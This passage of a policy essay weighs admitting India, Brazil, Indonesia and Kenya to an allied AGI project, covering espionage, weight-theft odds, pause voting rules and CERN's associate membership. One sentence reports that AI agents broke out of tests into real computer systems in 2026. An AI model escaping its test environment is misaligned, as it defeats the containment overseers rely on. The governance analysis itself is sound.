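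Analysts disagree about how serious the SCO's security work is. OSW (2017), a Polish research centre, called the joint exercises largely propaganda and the organisation little more than a place to talk. PISM, another Polish institute, concluded in *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Summit in China Consolidates the Anti-West Bloc* (2025) that the group was growing stronger in opposition to the West. The September 2026 summit in Bishkek gives some support to PISM's view. According to IPD's Pakistani database on the SCO, leaders approved the rules for an Information Security Centre and stressed the importance of signing a memorandum on AI cooperation, which members have not yet signed.

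The founders could ask India to stay out of both as a condition of joining. The charter's opt-out for joint projects might allow this, and India has already declined to endorse China's Belt and Road Initiative when eight other members did. This would be a much smaller demand than requiring India to leave the SCO.

### How secrets could reach Moscow or Beijing

Most of the security exposure comes from contracts and trade. India's arms purchases are the clearest example. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Russia's share of Indian arms imports at 36 percent in 2020–24, down from 72 percent in 2010–14. India operates Russia's S-400 air-defence system and makes the BrahMos cruise missile with a Russian partner. Its forces need Russian spare parts and advice for decades after each purchase, which gives Russian intelligence officers chances to recruit people and the Kremlin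 a way to apply pressure. The weapons themselves, however, give Russia no means of copying a model from a data centre in the United States.

Chinese telecoms equipment matters more in the other three countries, where Huawei has supplied much of the mobile network. A ministry that sends papers over a Huawei-built network should encrypt them, but an eavesdropper might still learn who is talking to whom. Brazil dealt with part of this problem in its 2021 5G auction by requiring a separate network for the federal government, with rules that in effect shut Huawei out. India kept Chinese suppliers out of its 5G trials the same year. *India and Pakistan Are the Newest Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation*, published by the NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, predicted that joining might bring India's cyber policies closer to its new partners', but the exclusion of Chinese suppliers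 counts against this.

The founders have similar weaknesses. German operators built much of their 5G network with Huawei equipment, and Chinese hackers got deep into American phone companies in 2024, even though those companies used little Huawei equipment.

Joint research with China is a weaker reason for concern. Brazil and China have built satellites together since the 1980s, and Indonesian and Kenyan engineers work with Chinese companies. But for years the most common international partnership in AI research was between American and Chinese researchers. The risk would be an engineer with access to the project's methods who also worked for a Chinese laboratory, and the founders would have to check for that among Californians too.

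Some founders may worry more about India's own intelligence service than about Russia's. In October 2024 Canada expelled Indian diplomats after accusing Indian agents of involvement in the murder of a Sikh activist near Vancouver, which India denies. Canada is one of the nine founders in Forethought's proposal and would have to agree to share secrets with India. The United States has trusted India more, signing agreements with it between 2002 and 2020 on protecting classified military information, encrypted communications and satellite data.

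Of the ways China could influence a member of an AGI project, trade pressure has the best recent example. An analyst told Business Standard that India imports well over 90 percent of its rare earths. After China cut its exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, Indian carmakers faced production delays. China resumed sales on condition that Indian firms certify that they would not re-export the material to the United States, and the firms complied. China could similarly threaten a project member's magnet supply, or Brazil's soybean sales, unless the government voted a certain way or passed on what it had heard.

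Chinese economic pressure seems more likely to change how a member votes than to make it hand over secrets. A government can defend a changed vote as its own decision, but it would probably lose its membership if the founders found out it had shared secrets. Japan and Germany are also exposed to this pressure because they buy Chinese rare earths, so admitting Brazil would extend an existing weakness to one more country.

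### Four levels of access

Membership can mean a vote on the AI's values, use of the model through a service, hosting a data centre, or holding a copy of the weights. Each exposes the project in a different way, and the founders could grant any of them without the others. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Access | What could leak | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|
| A vote, with briefings | Plans, test results, weaknesses in unreleased models | Low for votes on values, moderate for votes on unreleased models |
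| Use of the model over the internet | Its answers, which a rival could use to train an imitation | Low, since the founders can watch and cut off use |
| Hosting a data centre | The weights, if the site runs the best model | High if it does, otherwise low to moderate |
| Holding a usable copy of the weights | The whole model, permanently | Very high |

Members would need few secrets to vote on which values to train into the AI, because the board could publish most of the relevant papers. A vote on releasing a model is riskier, because the briefings would describe weaknesses that a thief could use to break the model's safeguards. The founders could let ministers read these briefings only in a guarded room and mark each copy to trace leaks, but a minister could still pass on what she remembered.

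A rival that can use a model over the internet can ask it millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Customers outside the project can try this too, so a member's access adds little risk unless the member gets looser limits than other customers.

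The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. The founders could reduce the risk of theft from a data centre by supplying its guards and engineers, or by putting an older model there. A usable copy is protected only by its holder's honesty. Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders avoids this, since one part would be useless to a spy.

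Of the four countries, Brazil and Indonesia could have subsidised use of the model and a vote on values with little security risk, whatever they do in BRICS. India would be a harder case only if it asked for what is listed in the bottom two rows of the table.

### A sum with invented numbers

A toy calculation shows how much the level of access matters. Suppose the project has *n* sites that hold the weights, and each has a yearly chance *p* of a leak, independent of the others. The chance that at least one leaks in a year is

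1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The figures here illustrate the method. Nobody knows the real probabilities.

| Sites holding the weights | Chance of a leak in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1% each | 8.6% | 36% |
| Nine at 1%, plus four more at 1% | 12.2% | 48% |
| Nine at 1%, plus four more at 3% | 19.1% | 65% |
| Nine at 1%, plus four members with no site | 8.6% | 36% |

If the four new hosts were as careful as the existing ones, they would raise the yearly risk of a leak by less than half. If each were three times as likely to leak as an existing host, the risk would more than double. Four members that voted and used the model but hosted nothing would add no risk in this calculation, which does not count what their ministers might disclose from briefings.

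The sites would not be independent. A flaw in the software that every site ran could expose all thirteen at once, and then the four extra sites would add less risk than the table suggests. But a competent spy looks for the weakest site, so the average may understate the risk from the extra sites. On these numbers, even the nine original sites alone would give the project more than a one-in-three chance of losing its model within five years, which is a reason to have fewer than nine.

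### Turkey, the Gulf and Klaus Fuchs

Belfield modelled his allied project on the F-35 fighter programme, which also provides the most relevant example of expelling a member. Turkey, a NATO member, had been a partner in developing the F-35 since 2002, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. In July 2019 Turkey took delivery of the Russian S-400 air-defence system, and within a week the White House announced that it would remove the country from the programme. American officials feared that Russian technicians would use the S-400's radar to learn how to detect the aircraft. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on finding other suppliers.

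Opponents of admitting India can cite Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 programme, since India also has the Russian S-400 air-defence system. The comparison is limited, because the danger came from running the S-400's radar near the aircraft, and a radar cannot collect data on a language model. The United States also sanctioned Turkey, but not India, for buying the S-400. The expulsion is more useful as evidence that one arms purchase can end a member's access after seventeen years in a programme. The treaty for an AGI project would need to settle in advance which purchases were unacceptable.

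Ties to BRICS and the SCO have not stopped the United States from approving sales of advanced chips to Gulf states. The Emirates belong to BRICS, and the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are dialogue partners of the SCO, a status below membership. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. G42 had already promised to remove Chinese equipment and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Washington evidently thought conditions on hardware, staff and suppliers mattered more than a government's ties to either group.

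Selling chips is very different from sharing a model. The Gulf buyers got chips but no vote and no secrets about unreleased systems, and the United States can refuse the next shipment if they misbehave. The Gulf deals would need several years without chips being diverted to become good evidence about hosting model weights.

Close allies can also be a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis, became a British subject in 1942 and went to the United States the next year with the British team on the atomic bomb. The Americans relied on British vetting, but Fuchs was a convinced communist. In June 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb, and he confessed in 1950. His spying did not result from any British treaty with Moscow, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist who also worked at Los Alamos, passed secrets too. Both men had direct access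 to the design, which a vote on a board would not have given them.

### What it costs to keep states out

A state outside the project has more reason to steal from it. The best example involves three of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal. In the early 1970s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany ran a joint company, Urenco, to enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch contractors. After India's nuclear test in 1974 he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, and he went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs. They became the basis of Pakistan's bomb, even though Pakistan had no vote in Urenco. Khan later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

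Pakistan was never a realistic candidate for membership in Urenco, so the Urenco case shows the harm done by exclusion, but not that admitting Pakistan would have done less harm. It also suggests that the founders of an AGI project should be more concerned about their contractors' employees than about Brazil's delegation.

States can respond to exclusion by building the technology themselves. Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets in 1946, and six years later Britain tested a bomb. India might do something similar with AI, though not soon. Excluded states can also move towards a rival. According to PISM, the 50 percent tariffs that the United States imposed on India in August 2025 helped bring the SCO's main members together. Excluding India from AGI might have the same effect on a larger scale, and India could offer China engineers, data or a site.

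In the toy sum, if leaving the four countries out raised the yearly risk at each of the nine sites from 1 percent to a little over 1.4 percent, the project would be no safer than with thirteen sites at 1 percent. If the yearly risk at each of the four new sites were 3 percent, exclusion would have to raise the risk at each of the original nine to about 2.3 percent to cancel its benefit. For members that hosted nothing, almost any increase in theft caused by excluding them would be enough to justify admitting them.

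Admitting a state could reduce its motive to steal from the project, which is a much stronger reason to admit India than the other candidates. China and Russia would be the most capable thieves, and they would be outside the project and try to steal from it whichever states it admitted. Excluding Kenya would add little to that threat, but India has a large intelligence service, so angering it could matter. However, admitting India would give Pakistan, which has stolen technology before, a stronger motive to steal. Members also spy on their partners, and membership would help India's service learn where to look.

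### Evidence that would change the balance

The founders could test for some of these risks before signing anything. They could give each candidate government marked but harmless papers for a year and see whether any surfaced in Moscow or Beijing. They could also inspect the ministries that would receive the briefings, to find out who supplied their network equipment and which officials had worked with Russian suppliers. If a candidate refused the inspection, that would be some evidence of a security risk.

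The Gulf chip sales will show whether conditions hold when a host also does business with China. The case for a guarded site in Brazil or on Batam would be much stronger if, after three or four years, American auditors could account for every chip in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh and found no Chinese engineers in the buildings, though a single diverted shipment would weaken it badly.

India has signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims, among other things, to prevent theft and unauthorised transfer of sensitive technology, according to the Free Press Journal (2026). If India prosecuted somebody for passing an American company's secrets to Russia, that would be stronger evidence of its commitment to this aim than its signature.

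The effect of exclusion is much harder to measure, because states hide their spying and nobody can watch the same country both inside and outside the project. Counter-intelligence agencies could check whether India's covert attempts to get nuclear technology fell after 2008, when the United States and other suppliers agreed to sell to it openly. If they fell sharply, admission would look safer than it does now.

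## Whether more members make a slowdown harder

Even if a project with thirteen members never lost a secret, it might have more trouble stopping than one with nine. The ability to stop is one of the main promised benefits of a joint project. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. To get far enough ahead of rivals to pause, the project it proposes would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The founders would therefore speed up AI development now to slow it down later, which is a bad plan if the board can't agree to slow down when the time comes.

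### Veto players and the default

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) explains why some governments find it hard to change policy. A veto player is a person or body that must agree to a change before it can happen. A change is possible only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so adding a veto player may shrink the set of possible changes but cannot enlarge it.

Suppose the project can pause training a model only if every member agrees. Germany would like to pause for six months, Canada for four and the United States for two. If each member accepts any pause closer to its preferred length than no pause at all, the United States will accept anything under four months, and Canada and Germany will accept those lengths too. If Kenya joins and would like three months, the limit stays the same, because Kenya would accept anything under six. If India then joins and would like one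 month, the longest pause everyone will accept drops to just under two months.

Tsebelis calls Kenya's case absorption, meaning that newcomers whose preferences fall between those of the existing members add no new obstacle, however many join.

The theory covers changes of any kind, so it doesn't predict that a large board will keep building. That depends on what happens if the board fails to agree. Extra veto players make training harder to stop if it continues until the members vote to stop it, but harder to resume if it stops at fixed points until they vote to go on.

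### Two illustrations with invented probabilities

If a halt needs every member's consent, and each member independently favours it with probability 0.9, the chance that all *n* members agree is 0.9^*n*, which is 39 percent for nine members and 25 percent for thirteen.

Now assume that any one member may halt the project, and that each independently wants to with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one of *n* members wants to halt it is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 61 percent for nine members and 75 percent for thirteen.

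| Rule for a halt | Chance that each member wants one | Nine members | Thirteen members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must consent | 0.9 | 39% | 25% |
| Two thirds must agree | 0.9 | 99% | 99% |
| Two thirds must agree | 0.5 | 25% | 13% |
| Any one member may halt | 0.1 | 61% | 75% |

*Illustrations only, with one vote for each member.*

Neither extreme looks attractive. Under the first rule, the board usually continues the project even when nearly all its members are worried. Under the last, a board of thirteen would stop the project at three out of four reviews, even though each member thought a stop necessary at only one review in ten.

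The two-thirds rule does much better when members broadly agree, and the four extra members then make almost no difference. They matter when opinion is divided, because the share of members in favour tends to be closer to the average on a large board than on a small one. So if average support is only a half, a large board is less likely to reach two thirds by chance. Part of the drop in the table is due to rounding, since nine of thirteen is slightly more than two thirds. Under this rule, the founders should worry more about the newcomers' views than about their number.

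Members would not decide fully independently, because they would all read the same test results. The more correlated their views are, the less the number of members matters under any of these rules.

Forethought's plan avoids the problem by letting the American majority decide the timing of training runs alone, so extra members could neither block a halt nor force one. The founders' kill switches would be the only way for anyone else to stop the machines.

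Another possible default is that any member could restart the project alone, for example because it held a usable copy of the weights. A pause would then last only as long as every member kept to it. The more people who can take a risky step alone, the more likely it is that one of them will, a problem that Bostrom and two colleagues named the unilateralist's curse. If each of thirteen members independently had a 10 percent chance of restarting, the pause would hold 25 percent of the time.

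### Vetoes for sale

A government that cares little whether the project pauses still has a reason to pretend to care, because other members may pay for its agreement. In 2006 the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent on average while it held one of the temporary seats on the UN Security Council. Governments also punish votes they dislike. The United States cut aid to Yemen soon after Yemen voted against authorising force against Iraq in 1990.

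The sums would be much larger on an AGI board. A company or a founder in a hurry might think it worth paying Kenya a billion dollars to avoid a three-month delay, and the Kenyan minister could build many clinics with the money. A member that could veto a pause could just as easily demand payment from the worried members for agreeing to one.

The International Whaling Commission went through something similar after its members voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions. Both sides then recruited new members, and critics accused Japan of using fisheries aid to win over small Caribbean and Pacific states. In 2006 the whalers' side passed a declaration against the moratorium by 33 votes to 32. But lifting the moratorium required three quarters of the votes, so it stayed in place. It still has a large loophole, because the rules let Norway object and continue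 whaling.

### What developing countries would vote for

The chances of a halt also depend on whether India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya would want one. Abungu, Malonza and Adan warned in 2023 that developing countries might oppose limits on training for the sake of growth, and events in early 2026 give that warning some support.

The New Delhi Declaration, from India's summit in February, is mostly about access. It gives security a full section but treats it as secondary to who gets to take part in AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that the signatories backed only voluntary, industry-led measures. The UN vote the same month to appoint its scientific panel shows that most governments want somebody to study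 the risks, but it is poor evidence about whether they would stop anything.

The mood changed over the summer, after AI agents broke out of tests and into real computer systems. On 21 September Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister who had once attacked the G20, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They and the other signatories made three requests:

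- companies should test models before release and let independent evaluators in;
- governments should coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to one another, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

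Støre compared the proposed international body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories did not ask for a pause, and the thresholds are still undefined. The Hindustan Times noted in September that the call is not binding.

Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Five of the countries belong to the G77: Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The last three are rich, so Kenya and South Africa were the only signatories from the poorer part of the Global South, unless you count Kazakhstan and Türkiye, which are outside the G77. No Latin American or South Asian leader signed. India, Brazil and Indonesia were missing, as were the United States, China, Britain and France.

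More governments joined later. Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October and agreed that experts would look at possible international mechanisms, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission supported the call (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)).

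Signing committed Kenya to nothing, so its signature is weak evidence. Signing would have committed the founders to nothing either, yet only four of the nine founding members Forethought proposes (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands) signed at the launch. Japan, South Korea, Britain, New Zealand and the United States did not. In February Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation in New Delhi, had said "we totally reject global governance of AI". If the United States is the member least willing to stop, then it already sets the limit on a slowdown under a consensus rule, and by Tsebelis's absorption rule Kenya's veto would not make one harder.

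A companion text from Paris, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), drew even fewer Global South states. Its first list has six states, and only Bahrain is outside Europe and North America.

Barbados hosted the next summit, on 23 November, and the small states wanted both safety and access. Participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and asked for shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country some basic computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be "a condition of the sale" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

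Poor countries have good reason for alarm. Low-income countries have six teams for responding to computer security incidents, while high-income countries have 500, according to a World Bank figure that the UN's technology envoy quoted before the summit. Mottley's switch would work well in an AGI project because it would stop the models only in Barbados. A founder could give every country such a switch without giving any of them a veto over the others.

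The two wishes conflict less than they seem to if the founders distinguish between kinds of pause. Clinics could keep using the current model if training of the next one were halted. But if the current model were withdrawn, the Kenyan minister would have to explain to patients why their AI doctor had stopped working. She might well support a training halt and fight a withdrawal. A country with its own AI ambitions, such as India, could resist even a training halt if it thought the halt would lock in rich countries' lead.

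### The Conference on Disarmament

That fear has already stopped one set of arms talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the main standing forum for negotiating arms treaties. The conference has 65 members and decides everything by consensus, including what to discuss each year. In 1992 its members finished the treaty that bans chemical weapons, so several dozen states can reach consensus when none of them objects strongly enough to block it.

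In 1996 India blocked the treaty banning nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where it passed by 158 votes to 3. The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and India is among those that have not. The Conference has produced no treaty since. In 2009 its members agreed to start talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, but Pakistan blocked them, arguing that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stockpile.

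The consensus rule caused the Conference's deadlock, even though the deadlock began at about the time the Conference admitted 28 more members, in 1996 and 1999. India and Pakistan had both taken part in the Geneva talks for decades by then, and the rule could have caused the same deadlock in a much smaller body that contained those two. Deadlock also favoured the blockers, because Pakistan could go on making material for bombs for as long as the Conference did nothing.

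### The Montreal Protocol

The most encouraging example is the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had used most of them, but use in China and India was about to grow quickly, and the treaty would eventually have failed without those two countries.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year an extra ten years to comply. China and India stayed out at first because they wanted help paying for substitutes. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover the extra costs of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries had ended nearly all their use of CFCs by 2010, and every UN member has now ratified the treaty.

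The voting rules matter as much as the money. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. The parties can use the same double majority to speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on the list, and the new timetable binds all of them, including those who voted against it. So no single state can block a faster phase-out, and the developed countries cannot impose one without majority support from the developing countries.

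The fund is also a side payment, but a much better one than a billion dollars before a vote, because donors pay for a factory's conversion under published rules, whichever way the government votes.

CFCs were an easier problem than AI. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support the limits, but nobody has a harmless substitute for AGI. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, which is how they traced a surge of illegal production to eastern China in 2019, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace. A ten-year grace period for training frontier models would be reckless, though few developing countries could use one. A grace period for rules on smaller models, such as the ones Brazil wants to train in Portuguese, would add little risk.

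### Rules for a wider board

The project can add members without weakening its power to stop if stopping is the default. The board could set checkpoints, for example before each training run several times larger than the last, and the project would continue only if two thirds of the votes approved. A new member could vote against the next run but could not block a halt. The whaling moratorium has lasted because its opponents need a large majority to end it.

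Danger may also appear between checkpoints, so the treaty could let any three members together order a sixty-day halt, which would lapse unless a third of the votes renewed it. Requiring three members would prevent any one of them from stopping the project alone, as a single veto allows. If each member wanted a halt at one review in ten, at least three of thirteen members would want one at 13 percent of reviews, compared with 5 percent for nine members. Enlargement would still make halts more frequent, but a project could tolerate that rate.

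Anyone trying to end a halt by paying members would also have to persuade enough sponsors to withdraw and enough other members not to renew it. A secret ballot on renewal would make this harder, because the buyer could not check whether the members it paid had voted as agreed. But it would also hide the Kenyan minister's vote from Kenyans, so the founders might prefer to publish the votes a year later.

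During a halt, members should keep access to the models already in service, unless those models are the danger. If members lose access, a fund could compensate them under fixed rules, as the ozone fund does. No member should be able to restart alone, which is another reason to split the encrypted weights.

Under these rules, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could always stop the project by withholding its approval at a checkpoint. It would lose the power to go on alone, which is the power the present administration is least likely to give up. It could also leave during a halt and continue with whatever computing power and weights it had, so the pause would depend on how much of both the other members held.

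## Partial membership: what CERN's associate states get

A state that can't get a vote on the project's training runs, or doesn't want one, might accept associate membership, with some rights of participation and reduced dues but no full vote. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954, is the best example to study because Pakistan, India and Brazil have all joined as associates.

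### How the status works

In June 2010 CERN's governing Council opened full membership to states anywhere in the world and created a new associate status (CERN, 2010). The Council wanted closer ties with countries that already worked on CERN's experiments, and the CERN Bulletin's *Broader horizons ahead* also mentions finding new resources.

According to *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis 2017), a set of slides by the official in charge of relations with associates, a candidate needs an established community of particle physicists, a sufficiently developed industry, and a government willing to pay for basic research. Most low-income countries would lack at least one of these. An associate pays at least a tenth of what it would owe as a full member, and no less than 1 million Swiss francs (a little over 1 million US dollars) a year. Its companies can then bid for CERN's contracts, and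 its citizens can apply for training and fixed-term posts.

Its delegates can attend the Council except in closed sessions, but they can't vote. Full members have one vote each, whatever they pay.

Unlike full members, associates also face a limit on how much money they can get back. Under CERN's *Eligibility Criteria*, the posts and contracts that go to an associate's citizens and companies in a year cannot be worth more than the state's contribution. An associate can therefore at best recover its money, and any net gain must come from what its engineers and students learn.

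### Pakistan, India and Brazil

Pakistan applied in 2013, signed an agreement in December 2014 and became an associate on 31 July 2015, as CERN Courier's *Pakistan becomes associate member state of CERN* (2015) reported. India was about as quick. Its cabinet committee on security approved associate membership in March 2015, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *India gets nearer CERN*, and India joined in January 2017.

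Brazil took more than thirteen years to become an associate member of CERN. The Council welcomed its candidature in late 2010, according to CERN Courier, and authorised talks in 2013, but Brazil signed only in 2022 and joined in March 2024. Recessions and changes of government in Brazil probably explain much of the delay, since CERN can move faster when a candidate is ready. The Council approved Ireland's application sixteen months after it was submitted, according to AlphaGalileo's *Ireland to become an Associate Member State of CERN*. If Brazil took as long to join an AGI project, it would probably join after the board had made its main choices, so the treaty would have to give new associates their rights when they sign.

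| | Pakistan | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate since | July 2015 | January 2017 | March 2024 |
| Dues in 2026, million francs | 2.0 | 18.9 | 11.0 |
| Researchers using CERN just before India joined | 33 | 194 | 132 |
| Researchers using CERN at the end of 2024 | 35 | 158 | 141 |
| Supply contracts, 2026–27 | At its ceiling | Below its share | Below its share |

*CERN counts researchers by the location of their home institute.*

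India expected to pay 11.5 million francs a year when it signed, according to The Hindu. By 2026 its dues had risen by nearly two thirds, and it was paying more than eleven of the 25 full members, including Finland and Romania, according to CERN's published list of contributions. Estonia pays about a ninth as much as India but has a vote because it is a full member. If India is paying the minimum, a tenth of what it would owe as a full member, full membership would cost it about 189 million francs a year, slightly more than Britain pays. India would then be paying an extra 170 million francs a year for one vote among 26, which may not be worth it.

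The contracts have been a modest benefit so far. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes India and Brazil as "poorly balanced" for supplies, meaning that their companies' share of the contracts is smaller than their governments' share of the budget. Germany and Britain, which are full members, are in the same position. *Mega Facilities for Basic Research*, from India's Department of Science and Technology, counts ten Indian companies in CERN-related work. Before India joined, it supplied parts to CERN free of charge. Business Standard reported CERN's director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, as saying that Indian companies could now win paid orders instead.

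Pakistan, by contrast, has used up its allowance. Its ceiling of about 2 million francs has to cover posts as well as contracts. If each post cost 100,000 francs, which is a guess, twenty posts would leave nothing for contracts.

Associate status does not seem to have brought many more scientists. The number of researchers from Indian institutes fell by almost a fifth, Pakistan's barely changed, and Brazil had been an associate for only nine months when CERN (2025) took its latest count. Indian physicists had worked on CERN experiments since the 1970s, according to India Writes, so they didn't need the status to take part. The United States is an observer with no vote, yet its institutes have 2,101 researchers at CERN, more than those of any full member. Formal rank seems to matter less than how many physicists a country can send and pay for.

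### Gain, waiting room or lesser rank?

Indian officials described associate status as a commercial gain. Arun Srivastava, secretary of the Atomic Energy Commission, told The Hindu that the Council took most of its decisions by consensus anyway, and that "the most significant outcome" was that Indian industry could bid for contracts. A Pakistani science minister made a similar case to visiting CERN experts, citing benefits to industry, skills and technology, according to Pakistan's Press Information Department. The experts suggested that Pakistan might support its own students through doctorates with CERN, which would make the training partly dependent on Pakistani funding.

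India and Pakistan are still paying for associate membership after nine and eleven years, and Brazil kept trying to get it for thirteen. That is better evidence of its value than praise from officials who signed the agreements, who rarely call them a bad bargain. Price clearly mattered too. The physicist Atul Gurtu complained in Down To Earth's *India seeks bigger role in CERN* that CERN's earlier terms for associates were "too harsh". Associates had to pay at least half of a full member's dues and could neither vote nor speak in the Council.

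Some European states are associates while they wait for full membership, which requires at least two years as an associate. Of the five states seeking full membership in 2010, Israel, Serbia and Slovenia now have it, and Turkey became an ordinary associate. Cyprus applied in June 2009 and became an associate in 2016, and CERN's inspectors visited in March 2022, according to the CERN Council. It was still waiting for full membership in 2026.

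India Writes advised India to become an associate and then seek full membership, but India is still an associate. CERN opened membership to countries worldwide in 2010, but Israel is still the only full member outside Europe.

An associate's position is also less secure than a full member's. Daily Times' *CERN reviews associate membership of Pakistan* describes a CERN team deciding whether to keep Pakistan as an associate for another five years. Associates generally treat the status as a lesser rank that is worth the price. That view is easier to hold when the price is low and the Council's decisions concern scientific equipment such as magnets.

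### Rivals inside, Russia outside

India and Pakistan both contribute to CERN's CMS detector. Indian research groups work on it, and CERN says Pakistan's atomic energy commission will make radiation shielding for it and for another detector, ATLAS. Both countries remained associate members after they fought each other in 2025. Pakistan joined first but could not block India from joining, because only full members vote on admissions.

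An AGI project could use the same arrangement to keep rivals from vetoing each other. But Pakistan would have far more reason to fear India having better access to AGI than it had to fear India knowing more about the Higgs boson. If both were associates with the same access to the models, Pakistan might accept India's presence more easily than if India alone had a vote.

A state can also lose its place at CERN quickly. Russia, then an observer, began talks about associate membership in 2013, the same year as Brazil. In late 2016 nearly a thousand researchers from Russian institutes used CERN, five times as many as from Indian ones. The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. CERN later let its agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse, and ended its cooperation with both in 2024, as Euromaidan Press' *CERN severs Russian science ties, three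 years after Ukraine invasion* recounts.

Most people would probably call that decision justified. It still means that associates of an AGI project should expect a fixed-term agreement to let the founders drop them easily. The founders should assume that any associate may leave, and give it only what they could accept losing.

### Why CERN is an easy case

CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. A physicist in Nairobi can therefore read about a discovery on the same day as a physicist in Geneva, even though Kenya isn't a member. Status at CERN still determines who takes part in the research and who gets the contracts.

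An AGI project would keep its main product, the model, secret, and the model would be worth far more than the contracts for building it. An associate state without access to the model would get very little. The board's decisions would also affect people's jobs and safety, whereas Brazil can lose an argument about a particle accelerator with almost no effect on its people.

Staff posts would also be a bigger problem for the AGI project than for CERN. They are one of the main benefits of associate membership at CERN, but an engineer who knows the AGI project's training methods could take them home, as A. Q. Khan did with Urenco's centrifuge designs. The founders could offer associates' citizens jobs in testing, translation and medical applications, which provide useful training and reveal fewer secrets.

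### A graded scheme for an AGI project

The founders could still borrow two of CERN's rules by basing dues on national income and not tying votes to dues. Poorer members could then vote without paying $10 billion for a board seat. The scheme below combines those rules with Forethought's categories of founders and states in good standing, and adds a way for states to move up.

| Status | Rights | Duties | Access | Moving up |
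|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding member | Writes the treaty; votes by share; holds a kill switch | Invests by share; guards its sites | Part of the encrypted weights; all briefings | Already at the top |
| Voting member | One vote each on the AI's values, releases, treaty changes and good standing | Dues by national income; strict security checks | Guarded briefings before votes; cheap use of models | Founders may offer it part of the weights after ten years |
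| Associate | Speaks on the board; bids for contracts; votes on cutting off any state's benefits | A tenth of a voting member's dues, or none for the poorest; lighter checks | Cheap use of models; training; help with a computing centre | Gets a vote after two years if it meets published criteria, unless two thirds of founders and voting members object |
| State in good standing | Share of profits; a hearing before any cut-off | Obeys the limit on training; attacks no member | Restricted use of models | May apply to be an associate; gets an answer within six months |

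Decisions on the subjects open to voting members would need two thirds of the founders' votes, weighted by share, and a majority of the voting members. India could plausibly qualify as a voting member, and so could an African Union nominee if the founders trusted the official it sent. Indonesia might prefer to remain an associate. Brazil could start as an associate while its tariff dispute with Washington lasts, then become a voting member without negotiating a new treaty.

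CERN limits the posts and contracts an associate state can receive according to the dues it pays. This would be a bad rule for an allied AGI project to copy, because if the founders waived Kenya's dues, Kenya could receive no posts or contracts.

### Would the associates be tokens?

CERN's associate states are close to being token members, since they have no vote and can't get back more in posts and contracts than they pay. They are more than tokens because Pakistani engineers get work they would otherwise be less likely to get, and perhaps because deciding by consensus gives Indian delegates some influence in discussion.

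In an AGI project, the value of associate membership would depend almost entirely on the benefits, so membership would be token if founders delivered only a few training places and a restricted chatbot. The vote on cut-offs would protect associates only if founders kept to the treaty.

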